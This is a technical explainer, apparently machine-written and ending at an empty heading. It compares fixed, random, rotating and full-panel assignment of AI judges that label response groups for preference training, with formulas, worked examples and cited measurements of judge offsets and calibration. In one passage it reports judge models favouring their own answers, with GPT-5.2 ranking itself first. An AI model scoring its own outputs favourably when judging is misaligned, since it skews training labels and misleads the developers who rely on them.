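# Fixed, random and multiple AI judges for labelling groups of responses: label consistency and cost

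## What AI feedback is and how judges are assigned to responses

AI feedback means training a language model on other language models' judgements of candidate responses. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is helpful, harmless or complete. People supplied nearly all such judgements until about 2022, but language models are much cheaper. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for studying training methods, put the price of 1,000 comparisons at $300 from people and $12 from prompted language models.

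To build a preference dataset, a developer samples several responses to each prompt in a collection, from one or more models. The responses to one prompt that are compared with each other form a response group. The developer then prompts another language model, the judge, to assess the group, and the judge's output is the group's label. Training makes the model more likely to produce the responses that the labels favour and less likely to produce the others.

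In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote 8 responses to each of 32 prompts. One judge compared 382 pairs of responses of similar length twice each, and gave the same verdict both times on 307 of them. Those 307 pairs became the dataset, with 240 used for training and 67, from eight other prompts, used for testing. A first training run on 89 pairs took four and a half minutes on a GPU. The resulting model won 18 of its 24 blind comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4.

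The same judge produced all of those labels. Another developer might split the prompts among five judges, or have all five label everything. These arrangements differ in cost and in which judges' tendencies affect the labels.

### Scores, comparisons and rankings

In scoring, the judge reads a prompt and one response and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses and picks the better one. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in AI judges, treats these as the two established methods. A ranking orders a whole group of responses from best to worst.

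Labels can be converted from one form to another. A ranking of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise preferences, so four responses give six and nine give 36. Pairwise comparisons can also be converted into scores. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, one judge compares all six pairs in a group of four responses. Each response scores 1 point per win and 0.5 per tie, for a total between 0 and 3.

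The cost of labelling depends on how many responses the judge reads at once. For a group of four responses, scoring each one separately takes four calls to the judge, comparing every pair takes six, and judging all four together takes one. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training tool-using agents, offers a single-call mode that requires the judge to return a strict ranking. The judges in *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, read responses in pairs but score each one for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. Its developers chose pairs despite the higher cost because they wanted more precise labels.

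### What training takes from a label

Two formulas do most of the work of turning labels into training updates. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and sets the probability that response A beats response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The gap between two responses' rewards determines the probability that one is preferred to the other. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r$, to make the preferences in the dataset as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward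 model and fits the language model directly to the pairs, using the same formula.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works from scores. During training the model writes a group of responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and each response $j$ receives an advantage, which *FairJudge* (2026) defines as

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The advantage gives a response's distance above or below the average of its own group, in units of that group's spread, and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A harsher judge that returned 6, 4, 4 and 2 would produce exactly the same advantages, so a uniform difference in severity drops out as long as one judge scores the whole group.

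Under this formula, when every response in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Coarse labels make this more likely. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* adopts pairwise comparison because a judge with only two possible verdicts, appropriate and inappropriate, gives tied scores too often. Less information is lost when only some of the scores are tied. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight responses, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 pairs in that group, 15 are tied and carry no preference, but the other 13 do.

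### Four ways to assign judges

A developer with several candidate judges has a judge pool, and has to decide which of its $K$ members labels which group.

| Design | Who labels what | Calls per group | Comparisons between judges that the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | One model labels every group | 1 | None |
| Random judge | One model, drawn at random from the pool for each group, labels that group | 1 | Average habits, measured on different groups; no agreement on the same group |
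| Rotating | Judges take groups in turn, so that each labels the same number | 1 | As for a random judge, with equal samples for all judges |
| Full panel | Every judge labels every group, and the developer averages the labels or takes a vote | $K$ | Average habits, and agreement on every group |

The table assumes that a judge labels a whole group in one call. Other ways of labelling multiply every entry by the same factor. For groups of four responses and a pool of five judges, a full panel needs 5 calls per group if each judge reads all four responses at once, 20 if each judge scores them one at a time, and 30 if each judge compares every pair.

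A developer with a fixed judge can repeat a call to see whether the label changes, but the dataset doesn't show what another judge would have returned. Random and rotating designs give each judge a fair sample of the groups, so the developer can check whether one judge scores lower than the rest or picks the longer response more often. The developer still can't tell how often two judges would agree about the same responses, because no group has two labels.

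Random and rotating assignment give similar results on a large dataset. With 10,000 groups and five judges, rotation gives each judge exactly 2,000 groups, and random assignment gives each about 2,000, usually within 40 or so. Neither guarantees balance within a small topic unless the developer runs a separate rotation for each topic. Rotation can also confine each judge to a single topic, which happens with five judges if the prompts cycle through five topics in a fixed order.

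*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the items first to avoid this. It defines random, rotating and full-panel assignment for benchmark evaluation, where judges score single responses to get an accurate average for the model under test. Rotation gave the steadiest averages for a given number of calls. A training set instead needs correct differences within each group, so this result may not carry over to training.

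### From forty people to one model

People were labelling groups of responses before AI judges were used. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce data for InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In each task, a labeller ranked four to nine responses to one prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons. The researchers first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Keeping all comparisons from a prompt in one batch prevented this and used less computation. The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Each set of comparisons came from one person's ranking, so the full dataset mixed the habits of many judges.

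Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labellers with a model, but only for judging harmlessness. For each prompt, a "feedback model" received the conversation, two responses and a written principle for choosing the less harmful one. The researchers trained on the probability it assigned to each response, not just on which one it chose. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which they combined with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

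The researchers observed qualitatively that varying the principle made the resulting preference model notably more robust than using one principle throughout. They chose the instruction at random but kept the same kind of judge. *AgentTune* uses a modern version of this technique, drawing the wording of the judge's prompt at random for every call so that a model in training cannot adapt to one fixed prompt.

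Later open datasets copied the pattern set by *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). *UltraFeedback* gathered 63,967 prompts and drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one. GPT-4 then read each prompt with all four responses and scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. Putting the four responses in one prompt was meant to stop the scoring standard from drifting between calls.

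There is some evidence that scoring the responses together helped. GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score in a separate call. A reward model trained with those overall scores reached 62.0% accuracy on WebGPT, a set of human preferences, while the version trained with the joint scores reached 65.2%. On three other test sets, the two models were within a point of each other. The joint scores also covered four aspects instead of one, so scoring the responses together may explain only part of the gap.

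### How recent pipelines choose judges

Developers of open pipelines have mostly kept using a single judge but upgraded the model. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) describes the labelling process for Tülu 3, a set of models and training data from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4o rates answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer becomes the preferred one. For the institute's next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers used GPT-4.1 instead.

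About half of the preference data for Olmo 3 was made without a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 chose among responses from 23 models, and another 125,000 in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. GPT-4.1 tends to prefer longer answers, and *Olmo 3* reports filtering part of the data to keep the two responses in a pair within 100 tokens of each other. The pairs made without a judge needed the same filter because larger models write longer answers.

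The judge that scores responses during training is usually a single model too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses eight responses per query and one judge per training run. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Judges* that researchers studying rubric-based training, where a judge scores responses against a written list of criteria, have focused on the rubric and rarely on the judge.

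In the experiments reported with RaRE, the same 4-billion-parameter model was trained under five different judges, with the rubrics held constant. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The gap between the highest and lowest final scores was about half the gain from the best run. RaRE uses a full panel of two judges, so both score every response, and it can remove from the update any response on which they disagree sharply.

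Some developers label the dataset with one judge and use others to check its labels. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was the primary judge, and three other models relabelled all 2,400 responses. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs from the new labels, 91.7% kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. *TaP* uses several judges to label the dataset itself but assigns them by price. GPT-4 was too expensive to label everything, so it labelled only responses to prompts it had written. Comparisons between GPT-4 and the other judges therefore hold only for those prompts.

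In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used an unusually large pool of annotator models to build a family of eight reward models of the same name. They started with at least nine annotators, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models. In the final stage, they added models with web search, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and replaced the weaker open models with stronger ones.

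For each pair, the pipeline retrieves up to eight similar pairs that people have already labelled and includes them in the judge's prompt as examples. It combines repeated answers from the same model, then merges the results across models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. This is close to a full panel, but it covers only the first stage, roughly one million of the 40 million pairs. For the rest, trained reward models select the pairs that need to be checked again.

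Labels made with human guidance and retrieved examples matched the human labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. Language models without either matched on 75% and 63%. The comparison varies the guidance but not the number of judges in the pool, so it does not measure how much the extra judges contributed.

A literature search up to December 2026 found no recent or production pipeline that draws one judge at random for each response group. The nearest case is *AlpacaFarm*, which randomised over 13 simulated annotators to label pairs of responses. Five of these were prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. *AlpacaFarm* also flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Both steps were meant to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators.

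The simulated labels imitated human labels successfully in one respect, because models trained on either kind improved for a while and then got worse as optimisation continued. Models trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not show this decline. The developers then tested the components separately and traced most of the effect to the flipped labels. Using the 13 annotators without the flips did not reproduce it.

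## Why one judge should label the whole group

A developer who picks judges at random can pick one for each group or one for each response. When one judge scores the whole group, its severity cancels out, as in the GRPO example above. If different judges score different responses, a response can win because its judge was more lenient.

### How the offset cancels

Suppose judge $k$ scores response $j$. A simple model of the score is

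$$s_{jk} = q_j + b_k + h_{jk} + e_{jk}$$

Here $q_j$ is the response's quality, $b_k$ is the judge offset, $h_{jk}$ is the judge-response interaction and $e_{jk}$ is noise that changes from call to call. Zhu and colleagues use nearly the same model for benchmark scores, but they leave interactions in the noise term. In both models, quality is the average score the judge pool would give, so a bias that every judge shares counts as quality.

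Subtracting one response's score from another's gives

$$s_{1k} - s_{2k} = (q_1 + b_k + h_{1k} + e_{1k}) - (q_2 + b_k + h_{2k} + e_{2k})$$

$$= (q_1 - q_2) + (h_{1k} - h_{2k}) + (e_{1k} - e_{2k})$$

The offset $b_k$ appears in both scores and cancels in their difference. A pairwise label depends only on the sign of that difference, and a ranking is a set of such signs, so the offset affects neither. If another judge $l$ had scored the second response, the difference would also contain $b_k - b_l$.

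The same thing happens in group-relative training. The group's mean score is $\bar{q} + b_k + \bar{h}_k + \bar{e}_k$, and subtracting it from each score leaves

$$s_{jk} - \bar{s}_k = (q_j - \bar{q}) + (h_{jk} - \bar{h}_k) + (e_{jk} - \bar{e}_k)$$

Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use. Leaving out interactions and noise, a judge that stretches or compresses quality by a positive factor $a_k$ gives the score $a_k q_j + b_k$. The group's mean is then $a_k\bar{q} + b_k$ and its standard deviation is $a_k\sigma_q$, so the advantage is

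$$A_j = \frac{(a_k q_j + b_k) - (a_k \bar{q} + b_k)}{a_k \sigma_q} = \frac{q_j - \bar{q}}{\sigma_q}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the scale factor as well. Real judges differ a lot in scale. Zhu and colleagues had five models judge each other on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10. The five models' averages ranged from 7.87 to 8.02 when Qwen 2.5 7B was the judge, and from 5.99 to 8.68 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

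*Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to trajectory planning, points out that dividing by the standard deviation weights each group by $1/\sigma$. A group with scores of 7.9, 8, 8 and 8.1 then has about as much influence as one with scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8, even if the small gaps are only noise.

### An example with two judges

In this example, four responses have qualities 6, 7, 8 and 5. A lenient judge has an offset of +1.5, and a harsh judge has an offset of −1. The last column shows the scores if the lenient judge scores responses 1 and 4 and the harsh judge scores responses 2 and 3.

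| Response | Quality | Lenient judge | Harsh judge | Mixed judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

Either judge alone ranks the responses correctly and produces the same advantages (−0.45, 0.45, 1.34 and −1.34). Mixing the judges reverses three of the six pairs, ranking the response of quality 6 first and the response of quality 7 last. The advantages become 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 and −0.45, so training would push hardest towards the third-best response and hardest away from the second-best.

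The lenient judge scores 2.5 points above the harsh one. Without noise, a pair reverses when its responses differ in quality by less than 2.5 points and the lenient judge scores the worse one while the harsh judge scores the better one. If a coin toss picks the judge for each response, that assignment has a probability of one in four. Five of the six pairs in this group differ by less than 2.5 points, so on average 1.25 pairs would reverse.

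Using different judges within a group is safer with pairwise comparison because the judge reads both responses in one call. A developer could split a group's six comparisons among several judges without their offsets affecting the labels. But the judges' preferences would still differ, and the results could form a cycle in which response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. One judge can produce cycles too, but it applies the same preferences to every pair.

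### How large the offsets are

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured judges' severity on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Twelve judges scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a difference of 219 points. The two judges' scores correlated almost equally with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores does not change their correlation with the human scores, so a developer who chose judges by correlation would not notice the difference in severity.

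Trained human raters differ much less in severity than AI judges do. On four sets of English essays, two human raters' average scores differed by 0.7–1.0% of the score range, while eleven AI judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Comparing eleven judges with two humans exaggerates the difference, but even on a matched measure, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, estimates a leniency offset for each of five judges that scored the same responses. The offsets are in logits, where a score $p$ between 0 and 1 becomes $\log(p/(1-p))$. They ranged from +0.560 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.541 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a gap of 1.10 logits, which is about a third of the range between the weakest and strongest models on the benchmark. A response that a neutral judge scored at 50% would get about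 64% from the most lenient judge and 37% from the harshest. In raw average scores, the judges differed by at most 8.2 percentage points, partly because the same difference in logits changes a score less when the score is near 0 or 1.

Offsets can also be large compared with a judge's own noise. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the lenient judges graded model-written solutions 6 to 18 points above the reference pool. When one judge regraded the same solutions, its grades had a standard deviation of 3.45 points.

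These measurements come from evaluation and essay grading, not preference datasets. Preference datasets use similar judges and scoring prompts, so offsets of this size are likely there too, but their exact values won't carry over. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of their five judges on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark for mental health support.

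### What does not cancel

Using one judge for the whole group removes the judge's average severity from within-group differences, but the interaction $h_{jk}$ remains. In Sunkavalli's data, average severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores and the interaction between judge and essay accounted for 14.3%, so the remaining source of disagreement is almost as large as the one removed. Variation between repeated calls to the same judge accounted for 7.8%.

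Essays on the same prompt resemble a response group, so these variances give a rough idea of how much a developer gains by using one judge per group. If one judge scores all the essays on a prompt once, about 72% of the variance between their scores reflects differences that the judges agree on. If each essay gets its own randomly drawn judge, the share falls to about 59%. One model's candidate responses are probably more alike than essays by different pupils, which would make mixing judges more harmful.

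Some interactions depend on a visible attribute of the answer, such as length. A judge might add a point to every long answer, so that a long answer of quality 6 beats a short one of quality 6.5. Subtracting the judge's average offset cannot fix this. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) groups comparisons by attributes and their combinations, and measures bias as the gap between the judge's confidence in an answer and how often people prefer it. Correcting all the groups at once reduced known biases on five datasets and improved the judge's overall performance.

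The interaction can reverse an average preference. On MT-Bench, the full panel scored GPT-5.2's answers 1.59 points above Qwen 2.5 7B's. GPT-5.2 alone scored its own answers 2.58 points above Qwen's, while Qwen scored its own 0.11 points above GPT-5.2's, which is consistent with self-preference. Having one judge score the whole group does not prevent such a reversal.

A judge's severity can also change with the quality of the response. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human reference on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this compression is a statistical artefact, because sorting essays by an imperfect human score puts some undeservedly high scores in the top fifth and some undeservedly low ones in the bottom fifth. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on the English essays, using one human rater's scores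 to sort them and the other's to measure the judges' deviation. The compression was clear on two of the four sets, absent on one and reversed on the last.

Uniform compression acts like a scale factor below 1, so it keeps the responses in the same order, and dividing by the standard deviation undoes it. But the compressed differences are smaller relative to the noise, and the division enlarges the noise along with them.

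A maximum score can erase differences between responses, and rescaling cannot restore them. On a scale that stops at 10, a judge with an offset of +1.5 gives responses of quality 7, 8, 9 and 10 scores of 8.5, 9.5, 10 and 10, so the best two are tied. A judge with an offset of −1 scores them 6, 7, 8 and 9, with no ties. This problem is realistic, since Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers on MT-Bench an average score of 9.88 out of 10.

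With pass-or-fail labels, a group of identical scores produces no update. A lenient judge passes whole groups of good responses, and a harsh judge fails whole groups of weak ones. If judges are assigned to groups at random, differences in their severity therefore still affect which prompts the model learns from.

### How noise spreads through a group

Centring the scores changes the noise but does not remove it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often a response gets an advantage with the correct sign. For a response one standard deviation from the mean of a group of size $G$, assuming independent, normally distributed errors, the probability is

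$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR is the variance of the true quality differences divided by the variance of the judge's errors. If the two variances are equal, the sign is correct about 88% of the time in a group of four and 86% in a group of eight. Larger groups do slightly worse because each response's own error makes up a smaller part of the mean, so subtracting the mean removes less of it. If the true variance is four times the error variance, the probability is about 99% in a group of four and 98% in a group of eight. The judge's accuracy therefore matters much more than the group's size.

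Repeating a call reveals only part of this error. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans, each meant to satisfy several people, and made 55 versions of each, changing the wording or layout but not the content. For good and medium-quality plans for eight people, scores varied about 2.6 times as much across these versions as across exact repeats. Scores varied less on poor plans, probably because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

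Because all responses in a group share a mean and standard deviation, an error in one score changes every advantage. In the example above, suppose the lenient judge gives the best response 8.5 instead of 9.5. The second response keeps its score of 8.5, but its advantage doubles from 0.45 to 0.90. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same groups twice with the same judge and found similar shifts across whole groups. Sometimes the two sets of scores produced training updates in opposing directions.

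### When scores are compared across groups

A judge's leniency or harshness cancels out only in comparisons within a group. If a developer keeps every response that scores at least 7, the lenient judge in the example would pass three of the four responses and the harsh judge would pass one. Filtering prompts by their average or best score has the same problem, since prompts assigned to lenient judges are more likely to stay in the dataset.

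Filtering by the gap between two responses' scores is safer because the offset cancels, but the scale factor still affects the gap. If the developer keeps only pairs at least 2 points apart, a judge that spreads its scores widely will contribute more pairs than one that gives nearly everything an 8.

Judges' offsets also affect a pointwise reward model, which is trained to predict the score of a single response. Two responses of quality 7 to different prompts could be labelled 8.5 and 6 because they had different judges. If judges are assigned at random, the difference can't be predicted from the text and acts as noise. If each judge covers its own topic, the model can learn to score one topic higher. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula avoids this because it uses only differences between responses to the same prompt.

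Sunkavalli's essay data suggest how much labels can depend on the judge when the threshold is absolute. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays passed on the human reference score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges.

A fixed judge can also change without the developer choosing a new one. All five model version changes in the study shifted severity, and the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points. If a provider replaces the model halfway through a labelling run, labels within each group remain comparable as long as one version scored the whole group. But a drop that large would make a filter with a fixed score threshold much stricter.

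### Calibrating each judge

Per-judge calibration puts scores from different judges on a common scale. The simplest method subtracts each judge's estimated offset from its scores. If groups are assigned to judges at random, the developer can estimate the offset from the labels already collected, as the judge's average score minus the average across the pool. If group averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average for a judge with 2,000 groups has a standard error of about 0.045 points. If judges specialise by topic instead, a low average could reflect a harsh judge or a hard topic, and the developer can tell which only by having different judges score the same responses.

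Standardising subtracts each judge's mean and divides by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, so it also corrects for how much of the scale the judge uses. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, tried both corrections on 12 models that judged each other's answers. Subtracting offsets moved no model by more than one place in the ranking, and standardising moved none by more than two. The offsets had mostly cancelled already because every model had nearly the same judges, except that the ranking left out the scores models gave themselves.

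Correcting for a judge's offset matters more when one judge replaces the pool. On the GIM benchmark, using a single judge without this correction biased estimates of model ability by up to 0.36 logits. After Patel and colleagues subtracted the offset, the bias was at most 0.06 logits, and no model configuration moved more than three places in the ranking of 53. A new judge needs its own calibration before its scores can be placed on the same scale.

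Aligning judges with people requires responses that people have scored, because aligning the judges with each other is not enough. Sunkavalli tested how many of these scored responses, or anchors, are needed. The judges' typical error on other essays was 191 points without calibration, 167 with a mean correction from 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to 100 anchors, which also corrects the scale, reduced the error to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores overfitted and reduced the error only to 178.

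So a few dozen anchors capture most of the available gain, but most of the error remains because the judges and the human scorers disagree about particular essays. With 100 anchors, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% of essays and wrongly passed 16%. Asking the same judge again doesn't correct these errors either, because it makes the score more stable around a value that is still wrong.

Calibration is specific to the task and the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the instructions in Portuguese, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but in English the correlation was 0.56. A developer who changes the scoring prompt should therefore estimate the offsets again. A model update can also make this necessary, and rescoring a small fixed set can show when it has. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably,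 but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100.

Calibration also matters when several judges score the same group and the developer averages their scores. The average offset is the same for every response and cancels, but a judge that uses a wider range has more influence on the result. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one of several summed rewards can change GRPO's preferences. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by standardising the rewards before combining them. It keeps the means and standard deviations fixed during training so that the scale does not drift as the model improves.

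### Group size and presentation order

A larger group gives the judge more to compare in each call but also creates more positions that can affect the scores. In *Agents-as-Peers*, each judge read all the models' answers to a question together. When the order was fixed, the model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher than when the answers were shuffled. The largest drop for any later slot was 0.16 points. Each slot in the fixed order always belonged to the same model, so part of these differences could reflect how that model's answers respond to a fixed order rather than the position itself.

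A bonus for coming first is an interaction, because it applies to one response and not to the others, so having one judge label the whole group does not remove it. Shuffling the responses separately for each group spreads the bonus evenly over the models that wrote them. This turns a systematic advantage into noise but does not correct any individual label.

Large groups also produce more ties when the scale is coarse. Twelve answers cannot all get different scores on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10. Margalit and colleagues counted 254,195 pairs of answers that the same judge had scored for the same question, and 89,992 of them, or 35%, were tied. They had instructed the judges to use at least three different scores when the answers differed in quality. Asking for a strict ranking removes the ties but forces the judge to put answers it rates equally in an arbitrary order.

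The question format should also stay the same throughout a dataset. *FairJudge* gives examples of judges that give one of two answers a higher score when grading them separately but choose the other when comparing them directly.

### Pairs from one group are not independent

The six pairs from a ranking of four responses carry less information than six separate judgements. Six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, while four responses have only 24 possible rankings. With nine responses, independent comparisons of every pair have about 69 billion possible outcomes, but only 362,880 rankings are possible.

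The pairs also share errors. The differences $s_1 - s_2$ and $s_1 - s_3$ both contain the noise in response 1's score. If the noise in every score is independent and equally large, the errors in the two differences have a correlation of 0.5. In the example, if the judge mistakenly gave the best response 6 instead of 9.5, that response would lose to all three others, and three labels would be wrong. The judge's bias is another shared source of error, since a judge that favours long answers favours them in every pair of the group.

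Positive correlation between pairs from the same group reduces the information they provide. Suppose a developer has 60,000 pairs from 10,000 groups of four and wants to know how often the judges choose the longer response. If outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard correction for clustered data divides the number of pairs by $1 + (6-1) \times 0.3 = 2.5$. The 60,000 pairs give about as much precision as 24,000 independent ones.

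Margins of error should therefore come from resampling whole groups, not single pairs. Margalit and colleagues did this by resampling questions at random and keeping every answer and score attached to each. Their margins were probably still too narrow, because their 420 questions contained only 346 distinct tasks. Each group should also stay entirely in either the training data or the test data. If its pairs end up in both, a reward model can score well on the test by memorizing responses from the training data.

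## Comparing the designs at equal budget

A full panel of five judges makes five calls per response and a single judge makes one, so a fair comparison gives every design the same number of calls. Zhu and colleagues did this for benchmark evaluation.

### The score model and its variances

Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times. The same five models then each scored every answer, which gave 4,000 scores per model under test. The researchers simulated each design 5,000 times at each budget by drawing from these the scores that design would have required.

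Their model of the score that judge $k$ gives to answer $j$ to question $i$ is

$$X_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + b_k + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score of the model under test, $\alpha_i$ is how much better or worse the model does on question $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is how much answer $j$ differs from the model's other answers to that question. The judge offset is again $b_k$, and these offsets sum to zero over the pool. Everything else is in $\varepsilon_{ijk}$.

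Suppose there are $n$ questions, $B$ judge calls per question and $K$ judges in the pool. The variances of the model's average score are

$$V_{\text{panel}} = \frac{K\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

$$V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

$$V_{\text{rotating}} = \frac{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

With five calls per question, a full panel uses all five on one answer. The judges' offsets cancel, but the average depends heavily on the quality of that answer, so the variance between answers contributes $K$ times as much as it would if each call judged a different answer. Random assignment covers five answers but may draw lenient judges too often, which adds the variance of the offsets. Rotation covers five answers and uses each judge once, so it avoids both problems.

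For Qwen's answers, the estimated variances were 0.266 between answers, 0.947 between judges and 1.486 for the rest. With 80 questions and 5 calls each, $nB$ is 400, and the formulas give

$$V_{\text{panel}} = \frac{5(0.266) + 1.486}{400} \approx 0.0070$$

$$V_{\text{random}} = \frac{0.266 + 0.947 + 1.486}{400} \approx 0.0067$$

$$V_{\text{rotating}} = \frac{0.266 + 1.486}{400} \approx 0.0044$$

Rotation therefore has 35% less variance than random assignment. A fixed judge does far worse on this measure because its offset stays in the average however many answers it scores. If the developer picks that judge at random from the five, the variance is $0.947 + 0.0044$, or about 0.95. The typical error is then almost one point on the ten-point scale, compared with 0.07 points for rotation.

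Subtracting the random-judge formula from the full-panel formula shows which of the two is better:

$$V_{\text{panel}} - V_{\text{random}} = \frac{(K-1)\sigma_\beta^2 - \sigma_b^2}{nB}$$

A panel of five beats random assignment when the variance between judges is more than four times the variance between answers. For Qwen, the variance between judges was 0.947, about 3.6 times the 0.266 between answers, so random assignment wins narrowly. For GPT-5.2, it was 0.339, about 4.5 times the 0.076 between answers, so the panel wins narrowly. For Gemini and Claude, the estimated variance between answers was zero. A second judge then adds as much information by scoring the first answer as by scoring a new one, and the formulas give the panel and rotation the same precision.

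### How often the top model changed

Zhu and colleagues also checked how often the top-ranked model under each design differed from the one ranked first when all the scores were combined. The table shows the results on MT-Bench at five calls per question, next to the variances for Qwen.

| Design | Answers scored per question | Variance of Qwen's average | Repetitions in which the top model changed |
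|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge, picked at random | 5 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Random judge | 5 | 0.0067 | 33% |
| Full panel | 1 | 0.0070 | 27% |
| Rotating | 5 | 0.0044 | 20% |

The full panel was slightly worse than random assignment for Qwen but beats it here, probably because Qwen was never close to the top score. Gemini averaged 8.75, GPT-5.2 8.72 and Claude 8.61, and the answers of all three varied little.

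A larger budget helps every design except the fixed judge. At 50 calls per question, the top model changed in 0.2% of repetitions with rotation, 2.5% with the full panel and 6.7% with random judges. With a fixed judge, the rate stayed between 49% and 51% at every budget. Even with all the data, the Llama judge ranked Claude first and the GPT-5.2 judge ranked itself first. The Qwen judge picked the same winner as the panel, but its full ranking correlated with the panel's at only 0.30.

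On MindEval, the three designs that use several judges hardly differed. With five or more calls per scenario, all three ranked the models almost perfectly. None ever changed the top model, because the gap between Claude's average (4.43) and the runner-up's (3.93) was large relative to the noise in each design. A fixed judge still changed the winner about 20% of the time, which is consistent with one of the five judges, Qwen, preferring GPT-5.2. The results on both benchmarks therefore support using several judges, but only those on MT-Bench, where the leading models were nearly tied, support rotating judges instead of drawing them at random.

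These comparisons hold the questions constant. If the developer wants an average that holds for questions beyond the 80, adding questions reduces the variance by more than rotation does. Qwen's scores had a variance of 1.530 between questions. Under rotation, 400 calls spread over 80 questions give the average a total variance of about 0.0235, while 400 calls on 400 different questions give about 0.0082. Training sets are usually already closer to the second design, with one labelled group for each of thousands of prompts. The judges then rotate from prompt to prompt, so each prompt has one judge and the judges are balanced only across the whole dataset.

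### What carries over to training labels

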